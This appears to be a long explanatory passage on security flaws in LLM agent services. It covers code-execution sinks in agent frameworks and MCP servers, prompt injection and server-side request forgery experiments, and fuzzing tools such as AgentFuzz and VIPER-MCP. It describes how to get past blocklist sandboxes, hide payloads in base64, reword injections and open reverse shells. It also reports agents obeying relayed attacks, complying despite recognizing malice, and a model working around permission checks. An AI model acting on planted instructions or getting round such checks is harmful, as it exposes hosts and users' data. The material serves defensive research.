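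It is unclear how often attackers do this in practice. Pedro, Coimbra and colleagues (2025) write in a later article, *Words Become SQL*, that public reports of customer databases destroyed this way remain rare, and they suspect limited disclosure is part of the reason. But they cite several catalogued flaws in popular frameworks, including some where an attacker could bypass a restriction to read-only queries.

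### LLMSmith's definition of a vulnerable function

Liu, Deng and colleagues studied model-written code in 2023 and 2024, when agent frameworks were new, to find out which framework functions would expose a service to remote code execution if a developer simply connected them to a web page. They call a function vulnerable if it takes a user's input, involves a language model, and then executes code that came from either the model's reply or the input.

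In symbols, let *I* be the user's input, *M*(*I*) the model's reply to it, *C* a piece of code and *E* a function that executes code. A framework function *A* is vulnerable if

*A*(*I*) → ∃*E* [ *E*(*C*) ∧ ( *C* ∈ *M*(*I*) ∨ *C* ∈ *I* ) ]

Calling *A* with the user's input *I* leads to some *E* running *C*, where *C* came from the model's reply or from the input. For example, LangChain's create_pandas_dataframe_agent gives the developer an agent that answers questions about a table of data. The user's question is *I*, the Python program the model writes in response is *C*, and Python's exec function, which runs whole programs, is *E*.

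The definition doesn't require missing checks or weak isolation, so taken literally, it would include a function that runs the model's code in a perfectly sealed container. But when the researchers found two routes to code execution in AutoGPT, they counted neither as a vulnerability, because AutoGPT ran the code in a separate container.

A research tool called LLMSmith searches a framework's source code for functions that run code or commands, then works backwards through the calling functions until it reaches one that application developers use. It found 51 such routes in 11 frameworks, and the researchers could use 44 of them to run arbitrary code. They reported 20 vulnerabilities, all in the ten frameworks other than AutoGPT. Nineteen allowed remote code execution, and the other, in the data-analysis framework PandasAI, allowed an attacker to read and write files. An attacker could trigger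 17 of the 20 with a prompt, while the other three required a loaded file or a direct request to the framework's API. Framework developers confirmed 17 of the 20, and 13 received CVE numbers.

### Attacks on 51 deployed applications

A flaw in a framework matters only if somebody builds a service on it, so the researchers also attacked applications on the public web. They first gave each application simple arithmetic to check that it worked. Some applications returned plausible but made-up output without running any code, so the researchers then asked for results that a model of that period could not produce without running code, such as the hash of a random string (a fixed-length code computed from the text). Twenty of the 51 applications passed. The researchers next tried harmless system commands, tested whether the host could contact outside machines, and finally tried to open a reverse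 shell, in which the host connects to the attacker's machine and accepts commands from it. This gives the attacker lasting control.

The researchers exploited 17 applications, 16 through remote code execution and one through SQL injection. They obtained a reverse shell on 14 of the 16, and in four of those they gained root access, meaning unrestricted control of the operating system. Two of the four services were already running as root. In the other two, faulty permission settings let an ordinary process become root.

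| Result | Source code public | Source code hidden | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploited | 14 | 3 | 17 |
| Application crashed or malfunctioned | 7 | 6 | 13 |
| Application could not run code | 1 | 9 | 10 |
| Users could not write their own prompts | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Protection against code execution | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Other causes, such as limits on queries | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| Total | 24 | 27 | 51 |

The overall success rate of one in three understates the danger to a working service that runs model-written code. Of the 34 applications that resisted, 13 did not work and 10 had no code execution to attack. Excluding those 23, the researchers exploited 17 of 28. They could identify a protection that stopped the attack in only two applications. Both ran the model's code in the user's browser with Pyodide, a version of Python, so the code never reached the host. This protects the host well, but Pyodide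 supports a limited range of libraries and can be slow to load.

However, the way the researchers chose the applications inflates the rate. For the first group, they searched GitHub, a site where developers publish source code, for projects that called one of six functions they already knew to be vulnerable. They found 453 projects and kept the 24 that had a working public site. For the second group, they searched app directories and social media for phrases such as "data analysis" and "chat with", and found 136 applications, 27 of them usable. Neither group is a random sample of agent services, so the study shows that exploitable services existed on the public web but doesn't measure what share of all services they made up.

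The researchers exploited 58% of the applications with public code and 11% of those without, and they attribute the difference to being able to read the source. That probably helped, but the way the applications were selected also contributed. Every application in the first group called a function known to be vulnerable, while a third of the second group couldn't run code at all. These figures therefore don't show that keeping its source code private would protect a company.

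### The same mistake in 2026: CVE-2026-26030

Semantic Kernel is Microsoft's framework for building agents. Microsoft demonstrated the flaw with an agent that finds hotels. When a user asks for hotels in Paris, the model calls a search tool and supplies "Paris" as the city. The framework removes hotels in other cities and then ranks the remaining records by how closely their meaning matches the request.

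The flaw is in the first of these steps. To compare each hotel's city with "Paris", the framework wrote a line of Python:

`lambda x: x.city == 'Paris'`

The program then passed the line to eval. The word between the quotation marks came from the model, and nothing prevented it from containing a quotation mark, which would end the city's name early and make Python read the rest as code. This works like SQL injection, except that the injected code is Python. The program only had to compare two strings, which doesn't require eval.

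The developers had added three safeguards against this danger. The framework accepted only a single expression of the kind shown above, rejected any that contained a name on a list of dangerous names, and ran the expression without Python's built-in functions. Microsoft's researchers got past all three with code that fitted inside a valid expression, used names missing from the list, and reached the operating system through Python's internal objects instead of the built-in functions. With a single prompt, they opened the calculator program on the machine running the agent.

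PandasAI's developers had also tried to restrict which words and functions the model's code could use, and LLMSmith's researchers bypassed those restrictions in a similar way. Python offers so many ways to reach the same operation that a list of forbidden names is unlikely to be complete. Microsoft's fix relies mainly on lists of what is permitted. A filter may now contain only simple elements, such as comparisons, arithmetic and fixed values, and may call only approved functions. Bisheng's numeric rule works the same way.

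The flaw affected only agents that ran a version of the Python package before 1.39.4 and used the search tool with Semantic Kernel's in-memory data store and its default filter, which limits the number of exposed services. MITRE's *CVE-2026-26030* (2026) recommends upgrading or, failing that, not using the in-memory store in production. Still, a large company with experienced security staff made the same basic mistake as the author of the search tool, about two years after researchers had documented it in other frameworks.

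### Flawed tools and tools that run code by design

Reports of remote code execution in agents often combine tools that run code unintentionally with tools that are meant to run it. For example, LLMSmith describes both CVE-2024-25835, which concerns a calculator in the framework Griptape, and CVE-2024-25834, which concerns a tool called PythonInterpreter in the framework Lagent, as executing code without checking it. The calculator's developer never intended it to run code such as "print(1)", which is what the Python interpreter is for.

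The calculator's maintainer can fix its flaw by replacing the sink, without losing any functionality. The interpreter can't be fixed this way because its purpose is to run code, so its safety depends on where that code runs and what the code can access.

The two situations also call for different evidence. Getting "print(1)" to run proves that the calculator is vulnerable, but not the interpreter, which is supposed to run code. For the interpreter, a tester has to show that the code can reach something that should be off limits, such as another customer's files. LLMSmith's attacks on live applications meet this standard in the 14 cases that ended with a reverse shell, because no data-analysis service is meant to give visitors lasting control of the host.

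Some cases fall between the two. The tool in aws-mcp-server was supposed to run only Amazon's commands, but it ran others too. PandasAI was supposed to run code within limits, but the limits failed. To classify such a case, an analyst needs to know what the tool was meant to allow, but developers often don't write that down.

All three tools of the data-analysis service have this problem. If a customer uses the web-fetching tool to fetch an internal administrative page, for example, the tool is working as designed. The company has to decide which programs, queries and addresses are acceptable before anyone can say whether a tool call is an attack.

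## How the model's reasoning step changes which attacks are plausible

The data-analysis service's web-fetching tool contacts any address it receives, including internal ones. To exploit this, an outsider has to get the model to write the right tool call. A model can carry out more of an attack than an ordinary website's parser can, but less reliably, so some attacks become easier and others harder.

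### What the attacker gains

The most obvious gain for attackers is that they can reach a function just by describing the result they want, as Pedro and colleagues did with their job-listing chatbot. On an ordinary website, they could call only the operations it offers to browsers, and they would have to know the format of each one. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian sketch a similar attack, constructed by analogy and untested, on an old system that accepts only XML, a strict format for structured data. The attacker supplies one dangerous line and describes the rest of the record in plain words, and the model writes a valid document around it.

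The model can also decode harmful input. Base64 is a common way of writing data as letters, digits and a few symbols, and it turns "print(1)" into "cHJpbnQoMSk=". A filter that searches incoming messages for "print" would let the encoded version through, and the model can decode it on request. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian describe a case on DeepSeek's chat site. The security researcher Johann Rehberger asked the model to decode a string and return only the result, which was a fragment of a web page containing a script. The site displayed the fragment without checking it, so the browser ran the script. This attack targeted a user's browser, not the host, but server code that executes a model's reply has the same weakness.

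The model can carry out several steps and respond to errors. On an ordinary website, an injected SQL command with a misspelt table name fails. In an agent service, the model receives the error message and can look up the correct name and try again. In *The Dark Side of LLMs*, Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025) gave agents an encoded program and instructions to unpack it and start it in the background. The program connected to the researchers' machine and gave them control of the test host. Most of the models they tested completed the sequence, and when the instructions came from a document, the agents still answered the user's question correctly.

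Those agents had detailed instructions, so the result is only weak evidence that a model would work out for itself how to get past an obstacle. Better evidence comes from *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a review of a system card (a developer's report on its tests of a model) that Anthropic published in September 2026. According to the review, Mythos 5.1 sometimes worked around broken permission checks to finish a task. No attacker was involved, but a misled model could be just as resourceful for an attacker.

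### What the attacker loses

SQL injection depends on every character arriving unchanged, but a model may correct a string, shorten it or drop a part that looks irrelevant. Lupinacci and colleagues gave three models a tool that runs ping, a program that tests the connection to a given machine. The attack text was a machine's address followed by a second command. When the text came straight from the user or from a document, the models passed all of it to the tool and the second command ran, but when another agent relayed the request, they passed on only the address and the attack failed.

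The researchers then replaced ping with find, a file-search program with an option to run a command on each file it finds. This time the attack succeeded with all three models, even through a second agent, probably because the harmful part was now a normal option of the program and no longer looked like a stray addition. A model's tidying is therefore a poor substitute for a tool that checks its own arguments.

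The attacker also loses repeatability. One failure against an ordinary parser shows that the attack needs changing, but a prompt that fails against a model might work on another try, so the attacker has to resend it several times before knowing whether to change it.

Unlike a parser, a model can decline to carry out an attack, or fail to act on it without refusing. *INFUSE* (2026) tested 19 models against instructions planted in the content they read and counted 19.6% of the attacked runs as compromised. No model explicitly refused in more than 1.0% of runs, so most of the failed attacks ended without a refusal. A company that looks for attacks by counting refusals in its logs would miss nearly all of these failed attacks.

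### The chance of success for one attempt

An attempt has to get through three stages. Let *T* be the event that the model chooses the tool the attacker needs. Let *A* be the event that the attacker's argument survives, meaning that it is still harmful in the form the model gives it. Let *C* be the event that the model issues the call, as opposed to refusing or asking the user to confirm. The chance of all three is

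*P*(*T*, *A*, *C*) = *P*(*T*) × *P*(*A* | *T*) × *P*(*C* | *T*, *A*)

where the vertical bar means "given". Suppose an attacker sends the data-analysis service 100 differently worded requests for an internal page. In 60 of them, the model settles on the web-fetching tool. In 30 of those 60, it has the right address. In 6 of those 30, it issues the call. The chance of success for one attempt is then

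0.6 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.06

The numbers are invented, but the conditions matter in practice. A prompt that spells out the internal address makes the argument more likely to reach the call intact, but it also makes the purpose easier to recognize, which may make the model less likely to issue the call. Multiplying rates from three separate experiments would therefore give the wrong answer.

An attacker who plants text in a web page first needs an agent to read the page. Lupinacci and colleagues put their whole planted instruction into a single passage to make the agent's document search likely to retrieve it. Their success rates therefore leave out most of the uncertainty about whether an agent will read the planted text.

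For any attack to succeed, the server must still carry out the model's tool call, and the resulting operation must do harm. An experiment that stops at the tool call therefore measures attempts rather than breaches.

### Repeated attempts

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

With *p* = 0.06, three attempts give about 17% and fifty give about 95%.

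Real attempts are not independent, which can make repeated attempts either less or more likely to succeed than independence would predict. Some conditions, such as the model, the developer's instructions and the list of tools, stay the same from one attempt to the next. Suppose the 6% is an average over many services, and that every attempt succeeds on 6% of them while no attempt succeeds on the other 94%. Fifty attempts on a randomly chosen service would then have a 6% chance of at least one success, the same as a single attempt.

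Automated attack tools, which write injections and keep the ones that work, also tend to repeat themselves. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes research in which tools that found a successful trick, such as telling the agent that the user's task is already finished, tended to reuse it in new words. One tool collected 7,132 working attacks and another 4,282, but the model that researchers retrained on the larger collection was easier to hijack afterwards. Once a model has learned to resist a trick, rewording it many times may give an attacker little more chance of success than trying it once.

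Earlier refusals can make later ones more likely because they stay in the conversation the model reads. An attacker can avoid this by starting a new conversation.

Attackers can succeed more often when they adapt to a model's replies. SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks* reports tests of 15 models by the network company Cisco, which compared single prompts with conversations in which the attacker adapted. The success rate was higher in conversations for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 (24.7%, up from 2.7%) and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 (16.2%, up from 3.6%), but lower for Amazon's Nova Micro (30.9%, down from 64.9%). Cisco's categories include hate speech and specialized advice, so its rates are a better guide to what models will write than to which tools they will call.

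A registered user of the data-analysis service can keep adapting like this until the quota runs out. An attacker who plants a web page may have only one chance, so *p* itself is the figure that matters for an attack on one particular reader.

If agents read a popular page 10,000 times and each reading has a 0.2% chance of success, the attack will succeed 20 times on average, whether or not the readings are independent. The data-analysis service runs every customer's tools on the same host, so any customer who asks about the page gives its author another chance to compromise that host.

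### The TicketOracle experiment

TicketOracle, the deliberately vulnerable concert-ticket site described earlier, allows a comparison of models in which everything else stays the same. In April 2026, Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian ran it with seven models and five kinds of server-side request forgery:

- Port probing: the attacker asks the assistant to contact a numbered port on the host, to learn whether a program is listening there.
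- Data leak: the attacker asks for the internal page that lists users' details.
- Deletion: the attacker asks for an internal address that deletes a user and confirms it.
- Blind deletion: the same, except that the server returns an empty response.
- Planted review: the attacker hides an instruction in a concert review, and an honest user later asks about the concert.

The researchers ran the planted review with the assistant's ordinary instructions, then with hardened instructions that listed the permitted addresses and told the model to refuse all others. The table gives successes out of ten.

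| Model | Port probing | Data leak | Deletion | Blind deletion | Planted review | Planted review, hardened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 6 | 10 |
| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 9 | 10 | 10 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-oss 120B | 3 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 0 | 7 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
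| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An attack on the same server flaw could succeed in every trial with one model and fail in every trial with another. The models sometimes blocked less harmful requests while carrying out more harmful ones. Gemini never helped with port probing, which changes nothing on the server, but it deleted a user in all ten trials. GPT-oss did too, though it never revealed the list of users. Part of the reason may be that a request to probe a port looks like hacking, whereas a request to visit an address and confirm the result looks like routine administration.

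The figures have several weaknesses. The ten trials for each cell ran consecutively in a single conversation, so they are closer to one long attempt than to ten separate ones. Claude's refusals, for instance, shrank from long explanations to nearly single words as the same request was repeated. Except in blind deletion, a trial counted as a success only if the assistant both made the request and repeated the result to the user, so a model that contacted the internal page without repeating the result would count as having resisted.

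The hardened instructions stopped every direct attack on every model. With the planted review, successful attacks fell from five to none on GPT-oss but rose from six to ten on Llama. When testing the hardened instructions, the researchers also added text to the review claiming that the list of permitted addresses now included the internal page. This new wording may explain Llama's result more than the hardening does. The list existed only in the model's instructions, and a false statement in a review was enough to override it.

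### Low-cost models and flagships

A company that expects heavy traffic has a reason to choose a cheap model. In the same paper as his permission check, Mellafe Zuvic compares 12 low-cost models with 15 flagships (a developer's most capable models). Each model read text containing an injected request for a dangerous action, which the text presented as necessary for the user's task. The low-cost models attempted unauthorized calls at a mean rate of 0.603, about 3.2 times the flagships' rate of 0.189.

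Rates varied widely among both low-cost and flagship models. Among the low-cost models, GPT-4o mini and GLM-4.5-Air made the unauthorized call every time. Among the flagships, GLM-5.2 had a rate of 0.087 and a preview version of Gemini 3.1 Pro a rate of zero, but some others had high rates. Price is therefore a rough guide, and a company would do better to test the model it plans to use.

These rates count attempts rather than breaches, because the test software blocked every real side effect. A trial counted as a success when the model issued an unauthorized call or revealed a secret marker. In a related test, two low-cost models tried to redirect a payment in all ten trials, and Mellafe Zuvic's check outside the model stopped every attempt. The deletions in TicketOracle did happen, but the site had no checks to stop them. Neither experiment estimates how often attackers breach real services.

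The rate of 0.189 is an average over different scenarios, not the chance that a second try will succeed. The tests ran at temperature zero, which removes most of the randomness from a model's output, so a failed prompt repeated word for word would probably fail again.

Rewording a prompt injection can make it much more likely to succeed. Mellafe Zuvic compared a crude injection with one that requested the same action but described it as part of the user's task. The success rate rose from 0.283 to 1.000 for GLM-4.7 and from 0.027 to 0.459 for Mistral Large. But with Latam-GPT, a model for Latin America, the rewording lowered the success rate in Spanish from 0.240 to 0.040, although he cautions that the model's trouble with the tool-call format might explain this. All these tests used one author's scenarios and a single message, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere.

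### Requests from other agents

Some services divide work among several agents. One exchanges messages with the user and reads documents, and another runs commands. The attacker's text then has to pass through two models, which ought to lower the attack's chance of success.

Lupinacci and colleagues found the opposite when they tested 18 models in July 2025 with the encoded program described above. Seventeen ran it after a direct request, 15 after reading a planted document, and all 18 when another agent passed on the request. Llama 4, which had resisted both the direct request and the document, ran the program for the other agent.

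The researchers conclude that models apply weaker safeguards to other agents than to people. But in their experiment, the second agent's only job was to carry out the instructions it received, so it may have obeyed because of its role, regardless of who was asking. Either way, the second agent didn't provide an independent check, and a company should not count it as one.

The headline figures also exaggerate how easy each attack was, because the researchers tried six prompts up to three times each and called a model vulnerable if any run succeeded. If each run had an independent 4% chance of success, a model would have a 52% chance of being called vulnerable after 18 runs. But the success rates for individual prompts were high too. The best prompt worked on 78% of the models when it came from a document, and on all of them when it came through another agent.

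In the direct-request test, five of the models recognized that the request was malicious and carried it out anyway. Testing whether a model can label attacks therefore doesn't show whether the model would refuse them.

### Models in late 2026

The successors to the models in these experiments resist injection much better. Anthropic's July 2026 *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 included results from a benchmark by Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI models. The benchmark measures whether an attacker who plants instructions in outside content succeeds within a given number of attempts. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes most of the figures, and the rest of the July results come from The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

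In December, Gray Swan (2026) launched a public tracker with its own tests of current models, which it says it funds independently. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* and Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* report the tracker's results for prompt injection. The July and December tests may differ in detail, so small gaps between their results mean little.

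| Model | Results published | Attacker succeeds within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | July 2026 | 2.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | July 2026 | 2.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | July 2026 | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | July 2026 | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | July 2026 | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | July 2026 | 20.0% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | December 2026 | 2.3% |
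| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | December 2026 | 2.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot) | December 2026 | 64.7% |
| Nemotron 3.5 Super VL (Nvidia) | December 2026 | 94.3% |

Attacks on Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time on one attempt and 2.0% within 15 attempts. If the attempts had been independent, the 15-attempt rate would have been about 3.0%. For Opus 4.8, the rate was 0.5% on one attempt and 5.5% within 15, compared with the 7.2% expected from independent attempts. In this benchmark, retrying helped attackers somewhat less than it would have if attempts were independent, but it still raised their chance of success about tenfold.

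A more capable model is not necessarily more resistant to prompt injection. Anthropic describes Opus 5 as no more capable overall than Fable 5, yet Opus 5 resisted injection slightly better. The ranking also depends on the test. Sonnet 5 did worse than Opus 5 on Gray Swan's benchmark, but The Decoder reports that attacks through a web browser succeeded 0.93% of the time against Sonnet 5 and 3.7% of the time against Opus 5 on its own.

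With two extra layers of protection, one that scans incoming content and one that blocks dangerous actions, attacks on Opus 5 failed in all 129 browser scenarios. If those scenarios were a random sample of attacks, a true success rate of up to about 2.3% would be consistent with that result. The result applies to Anthropic's own products with both layers on. A company that rents the model and builds its own agent service does not automatically get these protections.

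Resisting planted instructions is also different from resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to help with something its developer forbids. In July 2026, the research organization FAR.AI reported the results of 1,500 attacks on each of four models (*FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap*). It looked for universal jailbreaks, which get a model to comply with more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. Finding one cost about $58 on Grok 4.5 and $278 on Gemini 3.1 Pro, and FAR.AI found none on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

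In Mellafe Zuvic's comparison, GPT-5.6 Sol followed planted instructions 20.0% of the time within 15 attempts, while a preview version of Gemini 3.1 Pro never attempted an unauthorized call. A jailbreak is a request for something plainly forbidden, whereas an injected tool call may be an ordinary action, such as opening a file, that is harmful only because an attacker wants it. So a company that chooses a model for its strong refusals may be relying on the wrong measurement.

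Not all developers publish the right measure of attack success. In March 2026, VentureBeat noted that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.2 did not show how success rates change over repeated attempts, and that Google's card for Gemini 3 gave relative improvements without absolute rates.

### Whether longer reasoning helps

Many current models can write out intermediate reasoning before they answer or call a tool. The clearest comparison comes from Cisco, which tested xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning on and off. According to SC Media, attacks spread over several messages succeeded 88.3% of the time without reasoning and 43.5% with it. The result covers only one model, and the test concerns forbidden content more than tool calls.

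Reasoning can also help the attacker. *INFUSE* found that OpenAI's GPT-5 often treated planted instructions as required steps in the user's task. It carried them out and still completed the user's task in 94.3% of attacked runs. A model that plans carefully can fit a planted instruction into its plan, and a user who gets a good answer has no reason to suspect an attack. DeepSeek R1, which reasons at length before answering, complied with nearly every direct request in TicketOracle.

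What the model reasons about probably matters more than how long it reasons. The research on attack tools that Help Net Security describes also produced PIPETTE, a training method that teaches an agent to check before each action whether the action serves the user's request. Standard injection attacks succeeded less than 0.5% of the time against small models with this training. The training did not make the agents overly cautious, and one of them completed 64.95% of its ordinary tasks, up from 61.86%.

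This check is suited to catching planted instructions because it compares them with what the user asked for. It can't help when the user is the attacker, because the harmful action is then what the user asked for.

### Whether better models will remove the threat

There is a good case that they will remove much of it. In mid-2025, nearly every leading model would run a stranger's program for at least one of six prompts. By April 2026, Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian could not reproduce techniques like those of Pedro and colleagues against newer models, and telling a model to ignore its previous instructions no longer worked reliably. By December, attacks on the best models succeeded about 2% of the time within 15 attempts. FAR.AI's failed searches also show that persistent attackers do not always succeed.

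The main reply is that an attacker needs only one success. If each attempt independently has a 0.2% chance of succeeding, an attacker needs about 1,500 attempts for a 95% chance of at least one success. If the data-analysis service allowed 50 questions a day, an attacker with 30 accounts could send that many in one day. The measured attempts were correlated, so the true number is higher, and for some services no number would be enough. But the calculation also ignores that attackers improve their prompts.

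Experiments with persistent attackers support this reply. PIPETTE's small models resisted almost every standard attack, but attackers who rewrote their injections over about 250 tries succeeded on up to 10% of 40 tasks that the researchers had chosen as weak spots. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), from Gray Swan, several AI developers and two government institutes, report on a public competition in indirect prompt injection. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) says that 464 people made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 models, and at least one attack succeeded against each model. That is about 21,000 attacks per model, far more than most services would face from one person, but an automated attacker could easily make that many.

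Attackers benefit from better models too. In September 2026, Anthropic described Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 as having the strongest overall cyber capabilities of any models it had released. Many services will not run the most resistant models. A company that hosts its own open model to save money or keep data in-house might choose Kimi K3.1 Pro, for which Gray Swan measured 64.7%.

Some attacks do not depend on the model making a mistake. When the shop chatbot gave out strangers' order details, nothing in the customer's text could prove who owned a record. The review of Anthropic's September card still lists accepting unverifiable claims of authorization as a relative weakness of Mythos 5.1. A more capable model might be more suspicious, but it would need information from the server to know whether a claim is true.

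Better models therefore change which attackers the data-analysis service has to worry about most. A single planted page that one customer reads once is unlikely to succeed against a model as resistant as Opus 5. An account holder with many accounts, a script and a model to rewrite the prompts is still a serious threat, because they lose very little with each failure. If the web-fetching tool itself reliably rejects internal addresses, the last stage of the attack always fails, and further attempts at the internal page gain the attacker nothing.

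## Testing whether a prompt can reach a dangerous operation

A resistant model makes a flaw in a tool harder to exploit but doesn't remove it, so a company would want to find the flaw before a patient attacker does. The company can trace which functions in its code lead to a sink (a dangerous operation), or it can send prompts to the running service and observe the results. Neither approach works well alone on agents, so AgentFuzz, VIPER-MCP and ChainFuzzer combine the two.

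### Why code analysis overstates the danger

Static analysis examines a program's code without running it. To find taint-style vulnerabilities, an analyser lists the places where the code calls a sink and works out which ones an outsider's text could reach. Liu, Zhang and colleagues counted 828 such places in 20 popular open-source agents, but their tests confirmed only 34 flaws.

They then picked 83 of the remaining places at random and read the code. At 78 of them, nothing in a user's prompt could control what the sink received. Four had checks strict enough to stop an attack. The last was a real flaw, the two-message route in Devika, which AgentFuzz had missed because it tests one prompt at a time.

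Static analysis can produce many false alarms. LLMSmith, which relies on it to find candidate flaws, reported 342 vulnerabilities in the same 20 agents, and 10 were real. LLMSmith connects functions by matching their names, so it can infer a route that the program never takes. It also doesn't recognize checks that developers have written themselves.

LLMSmith also missed 25 flaws. Nine involved indirect calls, where the program chooses which function to call as it runs. The agent with three search tools does this because it runs whichever tool the model names, which can't be determined from the code alone. The other 16 involved sinks missing from LLMSmith's list, which had only three functions.

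AgentFuzz's own developers made this comparison, and a longer list of sinks might have recovered many of those 16 flaws. LLMSmith also did much better on the frameworks it was built to analyse, where most of the routes it found were exploitable. Still, its poor result on whole applications suggests that a reachable sink should not be assumed to be a vulnerability.

### Why ordinary fuzzing fails on prompts

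Fuzzing means sending a program many automatically varied inputs and watching for faults. A conventional fuzzer starts with a valid input, such as an image file, and changes some of its bytes. If a changed input makes the program run code closer to the target, the fuzzer keeps it and changes it again.

Changing random bytes in "calculate 1+1" mostly produces misspellings. These may have no effect or make the request unintelligible, but they are very unlikely to turn it into a request for a different tool. To reach another tool, the fuzzer has to change what the sentence means.

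Distance in the code, the usual measure of a fuzzer's progress, also fails here. Suppose the target is the permission-checking search tool. A prompt that triggers the ordinary document search is closer in meaning to the target than one that triggers a web search, but both may be equally far from the sink in the code. A fuzzer that measures only code distance would then give the better prompt no higher score.

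### AgentFuzz, step by step

AgentFuzz uses a language model, GPT-4o in the published tests, to write and revise prompts. It does the following for each call to a sink.

1. **Extract the call chain.** AgentFuzz starts at the sink and works backwards through the functions that call it, recording their names. For the search agent, the chain runs from eval to a function called "similarity_search" in a component called "ElasticsearchPermissionCheck".
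2. **Write a first prompt.** The model infers from these names what the component does and writes a request for it. Given a chain from "calculator" to eval, for example, it might ask the agent to evaluate 3 * (4 + 5).
3. **Run and score the prompt.** AgentFuzz records which functions ran and how close they came to the sink, in meaning and in the code. It usually develops the prompt with the highest score.
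4. **Revise the prompt.** If the agent chose the wrong tool, the model rewrites the request, taking account of earlier failures. If the right tool ran but a condition in its code blocked the value, AgentFuzz calculates a value that would satisfy the condition. It then finds the part of the prompt that the agent copied into the argument and replaces it.
5. **Confirm the result.** AgentFuzz inserts a harmless test value, such as "print(1)", and monitors the sink to see whether the value arrives.

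The score in step 3 is

*F* = 0.5*S* + 0.5*D* − *P*

*S* is the model's rating, from 0 to 10, of how well the functions that ran match the call chain in meaning. *D* is 1/*x*, where *x* is the shortest distance in the code between a function that ran and the sink. If AgentFuzz can't find a path, *D* is 0. *P* is a penalty of 0.2 for each time AgentFuzz has selected the prompt and 0.1 for each time it has selected the chain. The penalty keeps AgentFuzz from working on one prompt forever.

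Suppose a prompt has a meaning score of 8 and comes within two steps of the sink. AgentFuzz has selected the prompt once and its chain three times. The score is then 4 + 0.25 − 0.5 = 3.75.

In this formula, meaning can contribute five points, while distance contributes at most half a point for a prompt that is still one or more steps away. Without the meaning score, AgentFuzz found 27 flaws instead of 34, hardly better than the 26 it found by choosing prompts at random.

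The 34 flaws were in 14 of the 20 applications. Seven of the 14 had more than 10,000 stars on GitHub. The flaws had received 23 CVE identifiers by the time of publication. Testing took 69 hours of processor time in total, and model fees were at most about $7 per agent.

A harmless value that reaches a sink doesn't prove that an attack would work, because a model might pass on "print(1)" but refuse a harmful command. The researchers therefore tried to exploit all 34 flaws by hand on their own servers, and every attempt succeeded. In five cases they also had to get around restrictions on what the code could do.

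AgentFuzz found most of the flaws (25) using only its first prompts, with no revision. It found 19 when the researchers replaced those prompts with standard attack texts. A plain-language request for the right function is apparently much of what an attacker needs, although AgentFuzz got the functions' names from the source code.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues report that AgentFuzz found 97% of the known flaws, but only 35 flaws were known, and AgentFuzz itself had found 34 of them. The random check of 83 places is a more independent test. It found one missed flaw, which suggests about ten among the 794 places where AgentFuzz reported nothing, though an estimate from one case is very uncertain. AgentFuzz also spent only five minutes on each place, so a clean result is weak evidence that the place is safe.

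### VIPER-MCP and the scan of 39,884 repositories

AgentFuzz tests a complete agent. An MCP server contains only tools, so VIPER-MCP connects its own test agent to the server and sends prompts to that agent.

An ordinary static alert gives the file and line where untrusted input may reach a dangerous operation, but not which tool the agent has to call. VIPER-MCP analyses the code a second time to find the function that contains the line, then uses the function to identify the tool. It triggered flaws on 120 of 130 vulnerable test servers with this second pass and on 85 without it.

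VIPER-MCP also gives separate scores for whether the agent called the right tool and how far the attacker's value got towards the sink. It revises either the wording of the request or the value, depending on which is holding the attack back. If it reworded the whole prompt to correct the choice of tool, it could spoil a value that was nearly right.

Getting the value past the agent can be the harder part. In lanhu-mcp, a server for managing design projects, one tool accepts a web address that contains a project number. The server uses this part of the address in a file path without checking that it is a number. Sun and colleagues found that the test agent replaced their value with an ordinary project number, which made the request harmless. VIPER-MCP needed five rounds to get a working value through. It needed eight rounds for a command injection flaw in another server, context-sync, because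 the agent kept correcting the punctuation.

For the large scan, Sun and colleagues collected 47,647 public repositories from GitHub and kept the 39,884 that contained MCP servers written in Python, TypeScript or JavaScript. VIPER-MCP found 106 previously unknown flaws, 67 of which had CVE identifiers by publication. The researchers counted a flaw only if a prompt produced an observable effect, such as the contents of a forbidden file appearing in the agent's answer.

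That is about one flaw for every 376 repositories, but some of the other servers may also be unsafe. The scan covered only the three kinds of flaw in VIPER-MCP's threat model, with the same exclusions. VIPER-MCP also can't fully test a server that depends on an outside service it can't reach.

The researchers compared VIPER-MCP with two existing scanners on 130 vulnerable servers and 130 that two experts had judged free of such flaws. MCPSafetyScanner probes a running server without using its code. Cisco's MCP Scanner checks a server's configuration and has a language model assess the descriptions of its tools.

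| Scanner | False alarms on 130 safe servers | Misses on 130 vulnerable servers |
|---|---|---|
| VIPER-MCP | 0 (0%) | 10 (7.7%) |
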